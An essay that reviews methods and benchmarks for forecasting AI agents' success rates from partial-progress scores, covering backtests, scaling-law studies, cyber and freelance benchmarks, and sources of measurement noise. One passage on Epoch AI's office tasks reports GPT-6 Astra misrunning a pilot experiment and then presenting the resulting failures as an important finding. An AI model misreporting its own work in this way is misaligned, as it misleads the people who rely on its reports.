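When the forecast started from the release date, using the principal component as an intermediate measure reduced the error by about a third, from 12.5 to 8.2 percentage points. This is the best available evidence that an intermediate measure can improve a forecast for later frontier models. But when the forecast started from compute, using the Elo rating made it far less accurate than it was with no intermediate measure. The straight lines that linked dates and compute to Elo and the principal component all fitted the frontier models well, with R²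 above 0.91, so a good fit to past data did not guarantee a good forecast.

The ranking of the methods is uncertain. Few models in each test group were at the frontier, and the errors have no confidence intervals, so the difference between errors of 0.082 and 0.095 could be noise. All the models came out within about a year and a half, and some test windows lasted only two months. The published data also list one Elo rating per model. If those ratings include votes cast after the forecast date, the Elo versions used some information from the future.

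Some of the benchmark scores look unreliable too. Qwen2.5-72B is listed at 1% on hard mathematics problems and its predecessor at 38%, a gap that probably comes from a problem with grading or answer formats. More importantly, the six benchmarks mostly consist of questions with short answers, so the backtest provides little evidence about whether the same methods work on tasks where an agent has to complete dozens of steps.

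### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then applied the method based on dates and Elo ratings to agents. It came second in the backtest, but Elo ratings were available for almost all frontier models, while the benchmark scores used to calculate the principal component were not. The newest model in their data came out in December 2024, so the forecasts extended about a year ahead.

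SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity challenges, each have separate forecasts for simple and strong scaffolds. The simple scaffold gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens. The strong-scaffold forecasts used the best public results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

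The third benchmark, RE-Bench, contains open-ended machine learning research problems. A score of 0 is the level of the starting code, and 1 is the level of human experts' work. Pimpale and colleagues used METR's results for eight models and did not make a strong-scaffold forecast for this benchmark.

Epoch AI's review gives the best results at the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from its survey:

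| Benchmark | Simple scaffold, forecast | Strong scaffold, forecast | Survey median | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The strong-scaffold forecasts can be compared fairly directly with the results, since both concern the best publicly reported performance. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. The RMSE for the two is about 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest, but two results are too few to show that the method does worse on agents.

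The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because its curve assumed that models could eventually solve every task. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks have errors, and found that 87% of all tasks had been solved by at least one model in its own tests. It doubts that faulty tasks alone kept the best score near 80%. The Cybench result comes from the setting in which agents get no list of subtasks, so such guidance doesn't explain why that forecast was too low.

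The best models of late 2025 appear to have no published results with the simple scaffold, so nobody can properly score those forecasts. The best result on SWE-bench Verified was 27 points above the simple-scaffold forecast of 54%. That forecast could still have been accurate, because the two scaffolds had already differed by 29 points with the same model.

The RE-Bench forecast was probably much too low, though the size of the error is uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on five of the seven tasks, and including the other two could have raised or lowered its average. Its scaffold may also have been stronger than those used for the earlier scores. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside that interval, but a range of almost eight years is of little use for planning.

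The survey's median forecasts were similar to the statistical ones on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much closer to the actual result on RE-Bench. Respondents had a somewhat better starting point there, a best score of about 0.6 compared with 0.51 in Pimpale and colleagues' data. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model moved the median forecast on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

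### Predicting accuracy from smoother measures during training

Researchers who train models have far more often tested a closely related kind of forecast, which predicts a large model's accuracy from smaller or partly trained models. These forecasts use smooth measures such as pre-training loss or the probability a model gives to the right answer. Like progress scores, these measures can improve while accuracy is still close to chance.

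In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly models' scores correlated with their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, the share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

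Accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. On a question with four options, a model that gives the right answer 40% chooses correctly if the others have 20% each, but wrongly if one of them has 60%. Larger models often gave more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, and the amounts varied by orders of magnitude between questions. These variations don't cancel out in the average, because a change affects accuracy only when a wrong option overtakes the right one.

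Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations and did not forecast results for held-out models. However, agent tasks have a problem similar to the one they found. A progress score measures how far an agent gets along a correct path, but whether the agent finishes also depends on how likely it is to make a wrong move at steps it hasn't reached.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how often accuracy follows a simple curve as pre-training loss falls. Of 46 tasks re-examined from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, accuracy was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly. The 39% shouldn't be read as the share of forecasts that came true.

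The pattern for a task could also change with the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy changed direction in one study and rose steadily in the other, which used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A forecaster with only a few similar models could likewise miss a trend in progress scores. Lourie and colleagues note that their data came from only two projects and that better techniques may make such predictions more reliable.

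Newer work has found conditions under which prediction succeeds. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from compute. With Q for accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C for compute, their formula is

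−log(Q) = A ÷ C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted it to smaller training runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In a comparison of methods, the average error was 2.0% of the actual score, while two-step forecasts through the probability of the right answer had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies.

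Pimpale and colleagues found the opposite when they started from release dates. An intermediate measure probably added little for Krajewski and colleagues because they knew the exact compute of every model and kept the training method fixed, whereas a release date only roughly indicates what went into a model. Their direct formula was also less accurate on harder work, with errors of 9.7% on multi-step mathematics problems and up to 13.4% on programming. The team fitted it without any run that scored less than five percentage points above chance, which removes the part of the scale where forecasters most need a progress score.

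Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested a measure closer to a progress score. They gave a model an expert's worked solution and measured how well its predictions agreed with each word fragment. A model's predictions may match many of the right steps even when it can't solve the problem. The researchers used this measure over the first 80,000 training steps of one model to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for those from compute.

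The new measure gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Its advantage came mostly from avoiding large misses. Its worst error was 7 points, while the other two methods each had errors of about 13. Patel and colleagues chose among 80 versions of the measure using only early training data, so the test was fair in that respect. But the test followed a single model through training and included no agent tasks.

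*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) combines a smooth measure with past accuracy, which is close in form to the comparison that agent forecasters need. A neural network used both to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. The improvement could come from the smooth measure, the more flexible method, or both. Separating the two would require testing the same network with past accuracy alone.

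Results within one training run may not carry over to new releases, because developers usually change the training data between them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size or design changes.

### When the pace changes

A method can pass a backtest and then fail because progress speeds up. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend to METR's time horizons, using only frontier models released before coding agents became common. All eight later frontier models had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the forecast. With the β calculated earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model whose horizon was 3.6 times its forecast would succeed on about 78% of tasks where the forecast success rate was 50%.

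The eight misses aren't independent, since one change in slope would put all of them above the line. The researchers also already knew roughly when progress had accelerated before they chose where to divide the data. A growing window would have included the faster models as they appeared, and its later forecasts would have had smaller errors.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

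His forecasts from August 2025 were more aggressive than most, but two of them were still far too low. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that. His forecast of six hours for METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 did better and seemed on track, while most forecasters expected three hours, which models reached in April.

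The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%.

Todd's scoring is biased towards finding that forecasts were too low, because he published it in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A forecast is known to be too low as soon as the result passes it, but it can't be confirmed as too high until the deadline. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, for example, may turn out to be too high. The bias can't explain results that passed a forecast a year early, as on FrontierMath. But the benchmark forecasts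 in Epoch AI's survey were not consistently low. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, where the result was 80.9%.

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. He had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those gains are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is 0.20. Extending the trend in log-odds therefore avoids most of this mistake. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. A backtest that ends before such a change can't show which trend to use.

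## Benchmarks where partial progress and full success were both tracked

A backtest of progress scores would need benchmarks that report both partial progress and full success over a long series of model releases. Four benchmarks have at least part of that record. They cover a simulated computer network, freelance projects, a card game and the office work of a research group. Success rates started at or near zero in all four, but the testers published very different amounts of data on partial progress.

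### A 32-step network test

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An agent has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take control of the whole network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The progress score is the average number of steps completed per run, and a run succeeds only if the agent completes all 32. The network has no active defenders, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alerts, so the results don't carry over to well-defended networks.

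No model finished a run until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs.

| Released | Model | Runs | Average steps | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
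| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | – | 3 |
| Later in 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 10 | – | 6 |

All four models could use up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI does not mention changing the scaffold between the two rounds of tests. Its posts give exact averages only for the first two models and show the others on a chart.

The first round also included seven other models, going back to GPT-4o from 2024. None of them finished a run. Opus 4.6 had the highest average of any model before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 and the older models made a total of 40 attempts at the full budget, all of which failed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only 10 million tokens per run, so a trend line that starts with them would partly reflect the increase in budget.

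On this test, a model completed an average of half the steps two months before any model completed all of them.

The product rule can turn these averages into rough forecasts. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an average of 16 completed steps would correspond to 95.3% reliability per step and a success rate of about 22%. Opus 4.6 would then have had a 9% chance of failing all ten runs, as it did. An average of 22 steps corresponds to 97.6% reliability per step and a success rate of 46%, compared with the 30% that AISI observed. Both estimates were too high, but ten runs are too few to reject the rule. A forecaster who applied it to Opus 4.6 would have expected a somewhat better model to finish a fair number of its runs, whereas the success rate alone, 0 out of 10, was also compatible with a model that had no chance of finishing.

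Much of the next rise in average progress, from 16 steps with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview, came from runs that completed every step. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten runs, and the three full runs account for 96 of them. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only two more than the Opus 4.6 average.

The failed runs also got further than the roughly 13 steps the product rule predicts. This may mean that some steps in the second half of the chain are unusually hard and that agents that get past them tend to finish, but seven runs are too few to be sure.

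The success rates are imprecise too. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally capable and three of their 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. Similarly, if two equally capable checkpoints had nine successes between them, the newer one would have at least six about 18% of the time. The evidence that Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 is stronger than the success rates alone suggest, because it also completed more steps on average, but the size of each gain in the success rate is uncertain.

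AISI points out that a later version of the same model can change capability estimates without a new model release. A forecaster who dates progress by public launches would miss the newer checkpoint's rise from 3 to 6 completed runs.

AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 runs, the first time any model had done so. AISI gives no average number of steps for either version, so we can't tell from its figures whether partial progress rose before the success rate did.

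The failure of the first version is poor evidence about the model's ability to handle industrial systems. According to AISI, the model got stuck in sections that involve ordinary IT systems. Starting some runs after those sections, as in the milestone method, would have tested the industrial steps directly.

Results on shorter security tasks also improved long before any model finished the 32-step test. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task frontier models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens per task. The 32-step test still distinguishes the strongest models, but their scores on the shorter tasks are now too close to the maximum to separate them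 well.

### Freelance projects and pairwise ratings

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures partial progress with a pairwise rating instead of counting steps. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, covering 23 kinds of work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The benchmark's success rate, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

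For the Elo rating, evaluators judge which of two AI agents' work on the same project is closer to acceptable. They compare overall quality only if both agents completed the project. The professionals' rating is fixed at 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues considered scoring each project against a detailed rubric, but found that work could meet the items on a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

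The launch results in October 2025 included both measures. The later results below are automation rates only.

| Released | Agent | Elo rating | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Manus 1.0 | 509 | 2.5% | 6 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 0.8% | 2 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 468 | 2.1% | 5 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 454 | 1.3% | 3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 436 | 1.7% | 4 |
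| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 2.1% | 5 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 3.8% | 9 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | – | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 4.2% | 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 6.3% | 15 |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 8.3% | 20 |
| By July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 15.8% | 38 |

The project counts are calculated from the published percentages, assuming each agent attempted all 240 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's rate as 16.1% when the results came out in July. The current figure is lower by the equivalent of less than one project.

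Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the Elo ratings showed steady improvement, with newer models generally rated higher than older ones. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page that hosts one of the benchmark's leaderboards, makes the stronger claim that newer frontier models "consistently" rank higher. The launch ratings only weakly support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the five agents with a clear release date, had the lowest rating. But Grok 4 and ChatGPT agent, both from July 2025, rated higher than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September. The five agents' release dates also span only about four months.

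Neither Scale Labs nor the Center for AI Safety, which developed the benchmark with Scale AI, lists ratings alongside the newer automation rates, so it is unknown whether ratings rose before the automation rate did. The available data show only that ratings could distinguish between agents while all of them were failing at least 97% of projects.

At launch, the agents ranked in nearly the same order on both measures. The rank correlation is about 0.85 across seven results, which include GPT-5 on two scaffolds. The main exception was ChatGPT agent, which came third by rating but fifth by automation rate. This difference means little because so few projects were accepted, and two more acceptances would have put ChatGPT agent level with Grok 4.

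The ratings use far more information than the automation rates, because every comparison counts even when both agents fail. They also require finer judgments. Evaluators chose the same one of three answers in 56.9% of cases, compared with 33% by chance, though they picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Agreement on the automation rate was 94.4%, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also audited all the work that evaluators had accepted.

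Turning a rating into a success rate is not straightforward either. Manus was 491 points behind the professionals, which gives it a 5.6% chance of winning a comparison with one under the Elo formula, but its automation rate was less than half that. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the formula gives 3.3%, but the automation rate was 0.8%.

If a forecaster instead anchored the conversion to Manus's actual rate, an agent would need a rating of about 855 under the Elo formula to reach Fable 5's 15.8%. A straight line in log-odds through the results for Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro would put the required rating at only about 684. Those two results are based on six and two accepted projects, too few to establish which conversion is better. Even with a complete series of ratings, a forecaster would have been unsure how much success to expect from a given gain in rating.

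The automation rates do form a series, but they rose little at first. The difference between 6 projects for Manus and 10 for Opus 4.6 could be noise. A line in log-odds through those two results, dated October 2025 and February 2026, would have reached about 8% by July. That almost exactly matches the rate for Opus 4.8 and is about half the rate for Fable 5. The forecast was also sensitive to small changes in the results. If Opus 4.6 had passed three more projects, the same line would have reached about 14%.

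The setup changed as well. At launch, each agent had a budget of $30 per project and used either OpenHands or a scaffold from Scale AI that let it operate a computer screen. Opus 4.6 used another scaffold, Claude Cowork. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, and gave them:

- a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications
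- up to 24 hours per project, and a graphics processor where needed
- a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more
- a critic agent that reviewed the work and sent it back for revision

The grading changed less, since human evaluators produced all the published rates. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge but did not use it for those rates.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are the easiest to compare because they had the same scaffold, computer and critic. Fable 5 passed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Fable 5's bigger budget mostly offset its higher prices, though it may also have allowed some extra work. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is much harder to interpret because almost everything else in the setup changed along with the model.

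GPT-5 passed four projects with a command-line scaffold and two with a scaffold that operated a computer screen, so its automation rate was twice as high with the command line. Its Elo ratings were nearly the same, at 436 and 431 respectively. Most likely, the scaffolds were about equally good and the difference in automation rate was mostly luck. When only a few projects pass, a rating based on all the projects is a better guide to whether a new setup helps.

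The six projects that Manus passed were also worth less on average, at about $290 each ($1,720 in total) compared with about $600 across the benchmark. Weighting projects by price lowers its success rate from 2.5% to 1.2%. Accepted work at launch included sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. An agent could therefore have raised its automation rate by becoming more reliable at these kinds of project, without getting any closer to completing architecture or animation projects.

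### A card game with several difficulty settings

Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark has models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through the floors of a tower. The models play by clicking on the screen, for long stretches without help. A run succeeds if the model wins the game.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the strongest models now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting, where they had trouble winning any six months earlier. They still win far fewer at the hardest setting.

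| Models | Easiest setting | Hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, about April 2026 | Few wins, if any | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | 98% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026 | – | 20% |
| Others tested, October 2026 | – | Almost none |
| Best human players (estimate) | – | 85% |

In Slay the Spire, the obvious measure of progress is the number of floors climbed. But Mantell and Stewart's summary and Chen's *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (2026) both give win rates as their main results. We can't tell from win rates alone whether models were climbing higher before they began to win.

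Fujiwara (2026), in the Japanese news article *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, covers an October 2026 research paper that tested models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest setting of *Slay the Spire*. According to the article, the models struggled mainly in the second half of the game and died because they played too safely. If so, floors climbed might be a poor predictor of wins, because cautious play could help a model survive more of the early fights but leave it too weak for the last ones. A new model that took more risks might then climb fewer floors on average but win more often.

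Win rates at easier difficulty settings are a different kind of early measure. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the easiest setting and 17% at the hardest, a gap of about 5.5 in log-odds. If that gap were the same for every model, a model that won half its runs at the easiest setting would win only 0.4% at the hardest, and one that won 90% would win about 4%. This fits the finding that most models won almost no runs at the hardest setting. Win rates would therefore rise at the easiest setting well before they rose at the hardest.

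For forecasting, an easier version of the same task has an advantage over a count of floors, because winning it requires the model to complete the whole task. The assumption that the gap between difficulty settings stays constant is based on a single model, and harder settings may require skills that easier ones don't. Testing the assumption would require win rates at several settings for a series of models.

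The original game is almost a decade old, so models may have learned a lot about it from their training data. To check how much this mattered, Epoch AI's researchers also tested models on the sequel, released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while the best human players win about 95%. In log-odds, Astra was about 3.6 behind them in the sequel and 3.3 behind in the original. It therefore performed similarly relative to the best players in a game it had seen much less of. Mantell and Stewart likewise conclude that prior knowledge can't be the only reason for the top models' scores.

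### Office tasks with high scores and no passes

Epoch AI also tests whether models could do its own staff's work. These tests began in February 2026 with *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which researcher Anson Ho gave the best available agents some of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, but Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

The larger set of tests that followed, the Epoch Automation Reports, had 11 tasks as of October 2026. They covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Epoch AI gave each of six models roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

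*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) grades a model's work on each task against a rubric of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The progress score is the share of those requirements that the model's work meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

| Date | Models | Rubric items met | Met the employee standard |
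|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Best agents available | – | No (different tasks) |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% | No |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others | – | No |

In October, the two leading models met about 65% of the requirements, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. A month later, Hong found that stronger models still didn't meet the standard. This is the clearest case of a high progress score without success. However, progress was measured only once, so the result doesn't show that progress rose while success stayed at zero. A month is also a short time in which to expect a change.

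A simple calculation makes this result less surprising. If a model met each of ten rubric items 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten, and so pass the task, only 1.3% of the time. At 80% per item, it would still pass only about one task in ten. It would have to meet each item about 93% of the time to pass half its tasks.

Rubric scores are not comparable to the share of steps completed in a chain, because a rubric still gives credit for later items after a failure. Opus 4.6 completed 50% of the steps on the network test on average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 22% under the product rule. The leading models scored higher on the office tasks, at 65%, but this corresponds to a much lower success rate in the ten-item example.

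Hong and colleagues point out that the remaining items may also be harder than the ones models already meet. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing feasible experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An error like this can make a report useless even if the rest of it meets the rubric.

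Fable 5.1 had a different problem with graphic design. Despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, it produced a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to understand it. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Separate scores for these two kinds of work would therefore help a forecaster more than the 65% average, which could rise substantially through better coding alone.

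Eleven tasks with one attempt each are also a small sample. A model that fails all 11 could still have an average success rate of up to about 24% (one-sided 95% confidence bound).

The choice of tasks also lowered the success rate. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If the task had stayed, Fable 5.1 would probably have passed one of 12 tasks, or about 8%. If testers keep removing tasks once models can do them, the benchmark's success rate will stay near zero no matter how quickly models improve.

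## Why a rise in one metric may not be a trend

Epoch AI's choice of tasks could hide an improvement, and other features of a test can make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't. When a new model scores far above the last, the difference may be due to luck or to a change in the budget, scaffold, grading or tasks. The model may also have gained points in ways that don't help it finish real work. Testers can check most of these explanations without waiting for another model release.

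### Too few runs and too few tasks

Suppose two models each make ten runs at a 32-step task. The newer one completes six more steps on average, and for both models the number of steps completed has a standard deviation of 8 from run to run. The standard error of the difference is

8 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 3.6 steps

so the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, roughly one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true six-step gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 28 runs of each model.

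This is easy to miss because each run seems to contain a lot of data. Ten runs of 32 steps give 320 results per model. If every step were an independent coin flip, the standard deviation would be 2.8 steps per run and the gap would be 4.7 standard errors. But an agent that gets stuck at step 9 also fails every later step. With a standard deviation of 8 steps, a whole run provides about as much information as four independent steps.

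Small differences early in a run can also change the rest of it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, made 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Half the runs used a temperature of 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next token. Even in those runs, identical agents soon diverged. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same 93 tokens and then worded the next sentence slightly differently. One agent then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

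The success rate of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst passes through all 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine passes per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Success rates vary more between passes on shorter benchmarks.

Progress scores can vary just as much. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Gemini scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. A tester who ran each model only once could have found Qwen ahead by 0.70 or Gemini ahead by 0.60.

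In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how often small samples rank agents in the wrong order. They tested six pairings of a scaffold and a model, running each 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared three runs of one pairing with three of another, the pairing that was worse on average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the scaffolds apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model was clearly better over the full set of runs, by 7.1 standard errors, but the smaller model still came out ahead in 28% of comparisons between single runs.

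More runs don't help if there are too few tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks and by 0.300 on one of those tasks. If the family had six equally weighted tasks, that task would account for almost the entire lead. Recalculating the lead with each task left out in turn would reveal this.

Testers can also create false alarms by looking at many metrics and reporting the one that moved. With ten independent metrics and no real change, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant change at the 5% level. Metrics from the same runs are correlated, which lowers that chance but doesn't remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues made an image network's steady improvement look like a sudden jump by changing only how they scored it. Testers should name the metric before they see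 the new model's results, or confirm any interesting change on new runs.

### Different budgets and scaffolds

A model can score higher simply because it has more time or tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports on tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

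As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling of the token budget. Comparing an old result at the smaller budget with a new one at the larger budget would then show a sixfold rise even if the model were the same.

Giving every model the same token budget solves only part of the problem. Newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones, so the measured gap between an old model and a new one is smaller at a low budget than at a high one. Plotting success rate against budget shows how the gap changes. This needn't cost much more than testing only at the highest budget, since testers can record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. Runs at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. AISI cautions that its evidence covers only cyber tasks, and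 that METR's results suggest extra tokens may not help on all software tasks.

The scaffold can matter even more. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports a larger effect on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. Moving an OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, which suggests that agents in Terminus-2 had been running out of time.

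Testing an old model in the new setup separates the effect of the model from the effect of the setup. Suppose an old model scores 20% in its original scaffold and a new model scores 35% in a better one. If the old model scores 31% in the better scaffold, the change of model accounts for only 4 of the 15 points. The new model should also be tested in the old scaffold, because the gain from changing models may depend on the scaffold. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, switching to the larger model helped more than twice as much in one scaffold as in the other two.

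Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that companies that host models can change the software behind a model's name at any time, so a tester who keeps every setting the same may still be testing a different system. It is therefore best to rerun the old model at the same time as the new one.

### An automated judge that overrated newer models

Human grading is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge is an agent that opens the AI's work and the professional's in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold using four older agents. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of those agents' projects overall. The Center then tried the judge on two newer models.

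| Models | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older agents | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3-fold |

Opus 4.8's success rate was 5 points higher than the older agents' according to the human evaluators, but about 16 points higher according to the judge. The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so a forecaster who checked only the ranking would have trusted the judge's scores.

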